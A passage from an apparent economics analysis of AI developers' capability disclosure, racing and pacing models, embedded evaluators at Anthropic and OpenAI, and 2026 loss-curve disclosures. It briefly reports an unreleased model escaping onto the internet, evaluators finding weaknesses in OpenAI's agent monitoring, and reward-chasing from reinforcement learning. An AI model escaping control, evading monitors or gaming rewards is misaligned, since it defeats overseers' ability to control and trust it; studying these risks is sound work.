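Too much exaggeration can push strong developers to prove their claims. If four in five developers are weak, an unsupported announcement is worth only 3.6, so strong developers do better to pay for proof. They would also pay for it if weak and strong developers were equally common but investors assumed that any claim without proof came from a weak one. Investors who give unsupported claims the benefit of the doubt therefore give strong developers less reason to disclose evidence.

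*Certification vs. Credibility in the Presence of Soft Information* (Bertomeu and Marinovic, 2012) models managers who can pay to certify some facts about a company but not others. In the model, managers who are willing to lie are more likely to pay for certification, and unraveling may be incomplete even when certification is free. An independent score for a model already on sale is therefore a poor reason to believe what the developer says about its next model.

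## Committing in advance to reveal internal capability

A developer could make claims about its next model more believable by letting outsiders watch the work. It would have to agree to this before anyone knows whether the results will be favorable. In the disclosure models covered so far, the developer instead learns its type first and then decides whether to reveal it.

A promise to reveal everything often gains a company nothing, as in Verrecchia's model with a fixed disclosure cost and Kocourek's model of a patent race. An AI developer benefits from such a promise only if it leads others to act in ways that help the developer. This can happen when a disaster would ruin every developer. Two developers may both want to slow down but not trust each other to do it, and each may then gain by giving up the ability to hide its capability.

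### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that choose at every moment how fast to work, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A developer's capability $A$ is its total past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1.

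There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits can strike at any time, at a rate $\lambda$. Until then, developer $i$ earns

$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j},$$

so its own capability raises its profit at rate $\alpha$ and its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate $\beta$. Both discount future profits at rate $r$. They ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they didn't.

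Developers are pacing if both stay exactly on the threshold, and racing if both go at full speed. Suppose the danger $\lambda$ is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, so both prefer racing when $\lambda$ is smaller than that. If only one races while the other keeps pacing, its profits grow faster by a larger amount, $(1-g)\alpha$. When $\lambda$ exceeds even this, racing is a mistake whether or not the rival ever notices.

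Between these two cutoffs, both developers prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each would like to race while the other holds back. Only the threat that the rival will start racing too deters them, and the rival can't respond until it notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag, $L$, so that each developer sees its rival's capability only as it was $L$ ago. Their Proposition 4 gives three cases.

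| Danger | Can both keep pacing? |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | No, however short the lag |
| Between the cutoffs | Only if the lag is no longer than some limit $L^*$ |
| At or above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Yes, however long the lag |

If the danger grows with distance above the threshold, the comparison uses an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the growing danger. The middle case then also requires the danger to stay below the upper cutoff, however far capability exceeds safety.

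In the middle case, each developer paces as long as everything it has seen fits a rival that is pacing, and otherwise races for good. A cheat therefore has $L$ units of time before its rival reacts. By then it has a lead of $(1-g)L$, which it keeps. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds.$$

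The first term is profit while the rival is still pacing. The second is profit once both are racing, scaled up by the cheater's lasting lead. Pacing is worth $P=1/[r-g(\alpha-\beta)]$, and the longest lag that sustains it satisfies $B(L)=P$.

For an illustration with invented numbers, let $g$ be 0.5, $\alpha$ 1, $\beta$ 0.6 and $r$ 0.6. The cutoffs are then 0.2 and 0.5, and pacing is worth $1/(0.6-0.2)=2.5$. At a hazard of 0.3,

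$$B(L)=5\left(1-e^{-0.2L}\right)+2e^{-0.2L}=5-3e^{-0.2L}.$$

This equals 2.5 when $e^{-0.2L}=5/6$, so the longest lag is about 0.91 time units. At a hazard of 0.4, the same steps give $B(L)=(10-5e^{-0.3L})/3$, which equals 2.5 when $e^{-0.3L}=1/2$, so the longest lag is about 2.31 time units.

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 2.31 |
| 0.45 | 3.73 |
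| 0.5 or more | any |

So developers can sustain restraint under more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. Faster safety research also helps, because both cutoffs fall as $g$ rises. The time units are arbitrary, so we can't compare 0.91 with the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos.

A short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Racing is an equilibrium at every lag, because a developer that slows down alone gives up profit without reducing the danger, which depends only on whoever is ahead.

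The version with a lag also assumes that a model becomes dangerous only on deployment. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, suggests that internal models can be dangerous too. If so, a developer that cheated would face the risk before it earned the extra profit, which would make cheating less attractive.

### Willing beforehand, unwilling afterwards

This example keeps the hazard at 0.3 and assumes a lag of 2, which is too long for pacing to last. The table shows what each developer's future is worth relative to its starting profit.

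| What happens | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Both race | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A races in secret and B notices after 2 time units | 2.99 | 1.14 |

Each developer is tempted to cheat and fears being cheated, so both race and get 2.00. Suppose instead that both bind themselves at the start to reveal their internal capability within half a time unit, while deployment still takes 2. Cheating then yields only 2.29, so both can pace and get 2.50 instead of the 2.00 they get by racing.

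Now suppose there is no such commitment, and A has already been racing in secret for one time unit against its rival B, which is pacing. A's total is 2.54 if it discloses this and 2.99 if it says nothing until B finds out. So a developer that would have signed the commitment at the start refuses to disclose later.

Unraveling does not make the commitment unnecessary, because the developer wants its rival to think it weak, and a strong developer can easily produce evidence of weakness. Silence should expose a cheat, since a developer that has kept to the agreed pace has nothing to hide. But a cheat with two models can show the worse one instead of staying silent. Its rival can be sure there is no better model only if someone with continuing access to the company is free to look for one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator such as METR, which could track internal progress and so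 shorten or remove the lag. The evaluator would need to report only how far the developer has progressed, so rivals need not learn the developer's methods.

### Revealing only if the other does

In the example, a commitment by A alone achieves little. B could still race in secret for 2 time units and collect 2.99, so A would do better to race as well. A should offer to reveal its internal capability on the condition that B does the same.

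DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study such offers in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Each party can commit to revealing its private information if the other makes a matching commitment. They show that conditional disclosure can produce full cooperation in some cases where unconditional disclosure can't. A loses little by making the offer, because its information stays secret if B refuses. A may also learn something from a refusal, since a developer that intends to keep pacing has less reason to refuse.

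A conditional offer still has to be made early, because a developer that already has a large secret lead would reject it for the same reason it would not disclose that lead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton consider computer programs that can inspect each other's commitments. Companies can't do that, so whichever one hands over its figures first has to trust the other to follow. A third party with access to both companies could collect their figures and pass them on only once it had both sets.

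### How quickly the news has to arrive

A developer might also promise to stop development altogether. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two developers that advance at the same constant speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it ends once both have stopped. When one stops, the other learns of it after a random delay that averages $1/\omega$.

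If $\omega$ is below a threshold $\bar\omega$, news arrives so slowly that there is an equilibrium in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop may still exist. If news arrives fast enough, both stop in finite time in every equilibrium, although each would like the other to stop first. They may go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information, but the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

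With exponential profits like those above and a constant hazard greater than $\alpha$,

$$\bar\omega=\frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

Fudenberg and Koh's example sets $r$ at 0.1, $\alpha$ at 0.5, $\beta$ at 0.25 and $\lambda$ at 1. This gives $\bar\omega = 1/15$, so the average delay in news can reach 15 time units before endless racing sustains itself. As in their other model, this limit is higher when the danger is greater.

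Faster news that a rival has stopped can do harm if developers barely trust each other, each suspecting that the other may be a type that never stops. The two could agree to stop on the same date, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news helps a developer that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also gives a developer that has agreed to a common date a reason to carry on until it sees proof that the other has stopped.

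In the same example, suppose each developer sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. The agreement to stop together breaks down once the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Between those two values every equilibrium ends in disaster, so better monitoring makes matters worse if it shortens the delay into this range. By our calculation from the paper's formulas, this problem arises only when trust is very low. If each developer puts the chance above about 12%, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreement fails.

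### When knowing the rival's position makes things worse

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model a race in which developers skimp on safety to finish first, and the danger increases as they learn more about one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

A hypothetical race between two developers shows how information can do this. Each has a capability between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Care slows a developer down, so the one with the higher capability minus care wins. A developer receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 otherwise.

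| What developers know | Care taken by the winner | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 42% |

When both capabilities are public, a leader that takes more care than its lead allows can lose to a laggard that takes less. Two developers with a capability of 1 each would choose care of 0.5 if they knew only their own capability, but no care if they knew they were level. Information helps when the gap is wide. A leader at 1.2 would raise its care from 0.6 to 1 if it learned that its rival was at 0.1. But the leading AI developers appear to be close in capability, and revealing capabilities is dangerous when the gap is small.

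The result depends on each developer choosing its level of care once, with no chance to respond to what the other does. A developer can then use information only to judge how careful it can be without giving up too much of its chance of winning. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, developers keep observing each other and adjusting, so they can also use information to punish one that cheats. Which assumption fits better depends on how close the race is to ending. Developers have time to respond to each other if they expect to compete over many more AI models, but not if they expect the next one to decide the race.

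In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes that making a catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race, even though the players can choose when to act. The first to deploy an AI that matches people at all mental work takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe ruins both players whoever causes it. Waiting therefore offers no protection, and the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger favours restraint because, in their model, one developer's restraint can bring about the other's, whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already speeding up and will not be deterred. Tan also concludes that verifying research slows the race during development but destabilizes its final stage, because an evaluator's report that one developer was nearly finished might set off a last sprint.

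Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that full publication of research findings could remove the reason to race. In the paper's illustrative scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research spending, they would take 69 months. They would slow to that same pace without any rule if they all published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its own research added.

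This depends on complete spillovers, which earlier gave a leader its reason for secrecy. No developer would choose to be the only one publishing its methods, but all might gain if everyone had to. Gan acknowledges that publication in practice is late and partial, and that it would also help foreign rivals.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, companies could usually see an outside evaluator's results before deciding what it could publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR let companies drop out silently, so readers could not tell whether a missing company had taken part. METR also removed some supporting details without telling readers.

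On 12 September, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. It gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted much more control over publication.

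OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations on 16 November, and the terms vary widely.

| Evaluator | Subject | Limit on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
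| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Can use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

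thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the access is nothing like an employee's. He points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved, and no evaluator can read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property.

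A commitment has to restrict what a company can do later. Anthropic's agreement with METR does this to some extent, because Anthropic gave up its veto before it knew what METR would find. OpenAI's September pledge left the company free to decide the details later, and two months later it settled on much less than it had pledged. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, said he saw auditors haggling over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, given Altman's public promise.

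The choice of evaluator also matters, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to delay reporting bad news, and rivals would have to allow for that. Anthropic's other partners include Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

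METR has published several pieces of work on the two companies since the pledges. Besides the review of Anthropic's automated research described earlier, it lists a 20 October review of the August risk report's section on misbehaviour in high-stakes settings. Two days later, it reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents.

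A pacing agreement would require rivals to learn promptly how capable a developer's best internal model is, or how fast the developer is progressing. Most of the evaluators' work instead concerns whether models misbehave and whether safeguards catch them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed in September, has the same gap. Gan points out that it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster.

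Anthropic also treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, although rivals could use them to judge whether it was speeding up. Timing is also a problem, because Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, and a report published at the end would reach rivals no sooner than news of a model released at the same time.

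METR works with both companies, but the rules that protect Anthropic's secrets prevent it from comparing the companies' progress on their behalf, as a conditional exchange would require. METR's embedded team can't share what it sees at Anthropic even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Anthropic also withholds its model architecture, partly because evaluators may work for other developers. OpenAI's proposal for common limits on log-perplexity would at least give evaluators at each company the same number to check.

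METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is the closest thing so far to the report Fudenberg and Koh have in mind. None of OpenAI's four projects is designed to produce a similar estimate for OpenAI, so Anthropic would have to rely on OpenAI's own figures to decide whether it was safe to slow down.

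## What AI developers have revealed and withheld

OpenAI published its own figures on 22 November 2026, six days after it signed the agreements with its evaluators. Microsoft and Anthropic responded with theirs within two weeks. Companies usually disclose different things, which makes their choices hard to compare, but these three published the same kind of figure. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published such figures.

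### OpenAI goes first

Jakub Pachocki plotted the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. A model reads text as a series of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The scores below come from OpenAI, and we calculated the perplexities assuming it uses natural logarithms.

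| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | "Further transformative capabilities", as yet unknown |

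The chart ended with an unreleased model from November, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this measurement of its internal capability although no law required it to, but left out how much computing power and data each model used and which research ideas lowered the score.

Until 2026, the chart would have been much less impressive. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He also reports a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. A company that publishes only good news would have stayed silent through those three years and published in 2026. A company that had become alarmed by its own progress would also have published then, so the timing fits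 both motives.

The second motive came from Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit and no date, so the proposal did not yet bind OpenAI to anything.

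*OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, suggests two other motives. OpenAI may have wanted to stay in the news and to make itself the standard against which competitors report. OpenAI conceded that the chart would help those competitors, which makes its interest in common limits more credible than an appeal alone would. The concession doesn't rule out the other motives, because OpenAI could also have been willing to help competitors in exchange for publicity.

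### Microsoft and Anthropic answer

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, replied on X the next day that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. Suleyman said Microsoft's was in the "same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figure also showed that Microsoft was behind. OpenAI had already reached 0.76, and the difference of 0.059 is about three quarters of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The gap in intelligence may be larger than this comparison suggests, because OpenAI expects equal improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest achievable value. Verrecchia's model can explain why Microsoft would still publish the figure. Microsoft only had to be better than people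 would otherwise have assumed, and few would have expected it to match the base model of a recent OpenAI product.

Suleyman had made a bolder claim five weeks earlier. On 15 October he told employees that Microsoft had "a stronger pre-trained base model" than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. He said the comparison was private and confidential. In November he gave a number on OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI was in a position to contradict, and his claim softened from "stronger" to "same ballpark". He may have been describing different versions of the model, or a small lead may fit both descriptions.

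Few other developers could have given a comparable answer. In the statement, which thezvi quotes, Suleyman says that Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test and split text into tokens in the same way. He calls this access a special case. Developers that use longer tokens have fewer but harder predictions to make, so he suggests that they may need to compare bits per byte instead:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}.$$

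Suppose one developer's model has a log-perplexity of 0.8 nats per token and its tokens average four bytes, while another's has a log-perplexity of 0.9 nats per token and its tokens average five bytes. The first model scores better per token, but the second predicts the text better because it needs only 0.26 bits per byte, compared with 0.29 for the first. Comparing bits per byte still works only if both developers use the same text.

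Anthropic responded twelve days later, on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) and said he was "responding in kind". thezvi had thought Anthropic would probably have to wait until its post-listing quiet period ended on 14 December. It would have been too hasty to take the company's silence in late November as a sign of weakness.

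Kaplan's charts begin with Claude 1 in 2023 and end with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. 凤凰网 reports that the November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The August model's deployment lag was at least three months, because it was at least that old and still unreleased.

Anthropic did not reveal whether it was ahead of OpenAI in pretraining. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan warned that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic therefore showed competitors its rate of progress, whereas Microsoft disclosed its position relative to OpenAI.

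### A number that misses half the work

Kaplan published the curve partly to argue that it should not be used to set a limit. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A second Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

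| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

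Kaplan also warned that developers would find ways to understate their capabilities once a limit depended on measuring them. If they could not improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He preferred a combination of capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

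A loss figure reveals little about a company's reinforcement learning, so a developer can publish it without showing rivals how good that part of its work is. But investors also learn less, which reduces the reward for publishing. A developer strong in pretraining should favour loss as the common measure, and one strong in reinforcement learning should favour test scores. OpenAI's own models are good evidence for Kaplan's objection, whatever interest Anthropic may have in making it.

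Anthropic also disclosed information about its costs. Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and many had used far less, 凤凰网 reports. This could discourage rivals by suggesting that Anthropic is hard to beat on cost, or encourage smaller developers by suggesting that they could afford to build a leading model. The wording reveals little, because "most" leaves out the models that used more and "far less" gives no figure. McCandlish had earlier defended keeping details of Anthropic's research speed private, so he evidently thought it less dangerous to disclose an upper limit on computing power than a "roadmap".

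### Who should have spoken

The models covered so far make different predictions about which developer publishes first, which ones follow and which stay silent.

| Model | First to publish | Followers | Silent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure that outsiders can check | Anyone better than outsiders assume | Everyone else, almost at once | The weakest |
| Fixed disclosure cost | A developer whose news is worth the cost | Others whose news is worth it | Weaker developers |
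| Doubt about whether a developer has a result | An informed developer with a good result | Those that can no longer claim to have no result | The weak and the uninformed |
| Cost that rises steeply with capability | Possibly a middling developer | Other middling developers | Possibly both the weakest and the strongest |
| Disclosure in return for disclosure | A developer that wants an agreement | Others that want one | Those that intend to race or don't trust the offer |

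The version of the theory in which disclosure is free fits AI developers worst. OpenAI says that log-perplexity has long been its main measure of pretraining progress, yet it published nothing comparable for years, and Hindustan Times reported on 23 November that figures from other labs were unavailable. Outsiders did not seem to hold this silence against any lab. They began asking for the number only after OpenAI had shown that it existed. thezvi called on Anthropic, Google and everyone else to publish theirs, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said she hoped other companies would follow. Outsiders therefore learned what to ask for from the first disclosure, and Grossman thought that buyers who know what to ask do not need a disclosure law.

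A fixed cost of disclosure explains more if that cost, or the reward for disclosing, changed in November. OpenAI's wish for common limits may have raised its reward. OpenAI's permission let Microsoft show evidence it previously could not, and outside pressure made silence more damaging for Anthropic. But with so many possible changes, the model could fit almost any disclosure date.

Doubt about whether a developer has a result is consistent with Microsoft's reply and the lack of similar replies. Every large developer surely knows its own training loss, so none can claim to have no number. Most can still say that they have no number on OpenAI's test. Anthropic nevertheless published a curve in its own units, and Google could do the same.

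If disclosure harms more capable developers more, the strongest developer could be one of those staying silent. We can't check this because nobody has measured the companies' best internal models on the same scale. Kocourek's race model fits badly because it predicts that a rival never responds to a revealed breakthrough, but Anthropic responded with an impressive model of its own.

Anthropic's reply to OpenAI comes closest to one developer disclosing in return for another's disclosure. Kaplan responded to OpenAI's published curve with another curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But OpenAI did not make its publication conditional on a reply, and neither company promised to publish its next figure. Either can therefore stop publishing when it has something to hide, which the developers in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model cannot do.

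Google, Meta and xAI could be silent for any of the reasons in the table, or because their lawyers advised it. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They based the complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain competition, so a lawyer might well worry about replying to a rival's proposal for common limits. But the lawsuit can't fully explain the silence, because OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures while facing the same claim, and the consumers did not accuse Meta.

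Outsiders can reasonably become more suspicious of a developer the longer it goes without replying, but one day of silence is only weak evidence that its figure is bad. In an invented example, outsiders start out thinking the developer is equally likely to have a good figure or a bad one. A developer with a bad figure never publishes it. One with a good figure needs time to get approval, and is equally likely to publish on any of the next 30 days. The chance that the figure is bad then rises from 50% at the start to 51% after one day of silence, 63% after 12 days and 86% after 25 days.

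### Mathematics that anyone can check

Developers have published mathematical results much more readily than measurements. OpenAI announced mathematical results from an unreleased model months before it disclosed that the same model had broken out onto the internet. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. thezvi adds that Google has also been publishing proofs.

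All the models predict this behaviour. A proof impresses investors and customers, outsiders can check it, and it does not show rivals how the developer trained its AI. A proof also reveals that an AI can solve such problems, which may encourage a rival to try, but this matters little if the rival is already trying.

Google's choices are more informative. If it publishes proofs but no loss curve, it must see a difference between the two kinds of information, because neither general secrecy nor a shortage of good news would explain publishing only the proofs. A loss curve would let competitors judge Google's pretraining and would show bad years as well as good ones, whereas Google can choose which proofs to publish.

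Proofs are also poor evidence about deployment lag because they don't show which model version produced them or when. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld this kind of date from their joint statement on cryptography.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that AI speeds up their research, but neither has published a figure that outsiders could compare with the other's. Anthropic published only that the speedup was significant and had not yet reached a factor of two. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its 2026 models mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and "only in a smaller part" to automation.

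That phrase could mean anything from almost nothing to nearly half. If OpenAI knew the share and wanted regulators to think it small, a sceptical reader would guess a figure near the top of that range, as with Anthropic's factor of two. But OpenAI may have no reliable figure, because its researchers would have to estimate what they would have achieved without AI and can't repeat the year without it to check. Dye's explanation is therefore stronger here than it is for training loss.

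OpenAI also has interests that conflict with its wish to look safe. Investors may like to hear that AI is already designing better AI, but rivals would learn from a clear statement whether to invest in the same approach. A vague statement gives each audience something it can accept.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section on the model's ability to improve AI systems and another on its use inside the company. Tests of a model's abilities don't show how much it speeds up a company's research, which also depends on the company's staff, its computing power and how much work it gives the model. Even with a good system card, outsiders can therefore only guess how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

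METR came closest to supplying that figure for Anthropic, before Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version of its October assessment. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by thezvi, had no inside information but strongly suspected that the full version contained the equivalent of OpenAI's perplexity scores. If he was right, in December Anthropic published a kind of data it had considered too sensitive to release in October.

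Publishing its loss curve may have become less harmful to Anthropic once OpenAI had published its own steep curve, because a rival then learned less from seeing that Anthropic had one too. Anthropic may also have become more willing to publish because OpenAI had done so first. If Calvin was wrong, the deleted passages are still secret and probably cover something that Anthropic values more than its loss curve.

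Calvin also argued that OpenAI's decision to publish proves that such data can't be very commercially sensitive. That doesn't follow, because a company will publish even very sensitive data if it expects the benefit to outweigh the harm, and Pachocki described the decision in those terms. Worry about trade secrets also led both companies to seek control over what evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

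### Late and missing safety reports

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without ever publishing a system card, or safety report, for it, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new public models. The promise didn't clearly require them to publish on the day of release, so Google may have technically kept it.

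Customers could try both models, so neither company was hiding general capability. Rivals would have gained little from the missing reports, so proprietary cost is a weak explanation for withholding them. Transformer notes that for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested its model for dangers. Dye's disclosure model describes this situation, in which a company with a bad result can pass for one with no result.

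A more mundane explanation is that the reports were not ready and the companies did not want to delay their products. Competition would then cause late disclosure without anyone intending to hide anything. Google's results should have been worse than those in reports that came out on time if it had been hiding something, but no different if it was only rushed, though two cases are too few to test this.

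By 2026 the leading companies were publishing more. Anthropic published a report on Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, dated 17 November, has separate sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. California now requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, so the increase doesn't show that companies have become more willing to volunteer information. The reports from 2025 are better evidence of what developers disclosed when they had a choice.

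### Leads that became public after they had shrunk

Anthropic described what it had lost by holding back Mythos only afterwards. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Had he written this in the spring, rivals would have learned how far behind they were while they could still use the information. By October the lead had shrunk, and admitting to it did Anthropic little harm. Zhu's explanation for delayed announcements fits this case well, although Amodei may simply have been answering critics who doubted that Anthropic had ever slowed down.

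Anthropic announced its next delay, to pretraining, while the delay was still under way. In the announcement on 30 November, Amodei gave details that outsiders cannot check, including that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. He also acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing, which would make up for some of the delay. This admission is more believable than the rest of the announcement because it weakens Anthropic's claim to restraint.

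Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement with a general proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans. Anthropic's reply, which contained internal data, had taken twelve days. Checking figures takes time, but we would also expect this difference if revealing data can hurt a company and making a general proposal does not.

### What would tell the models apart

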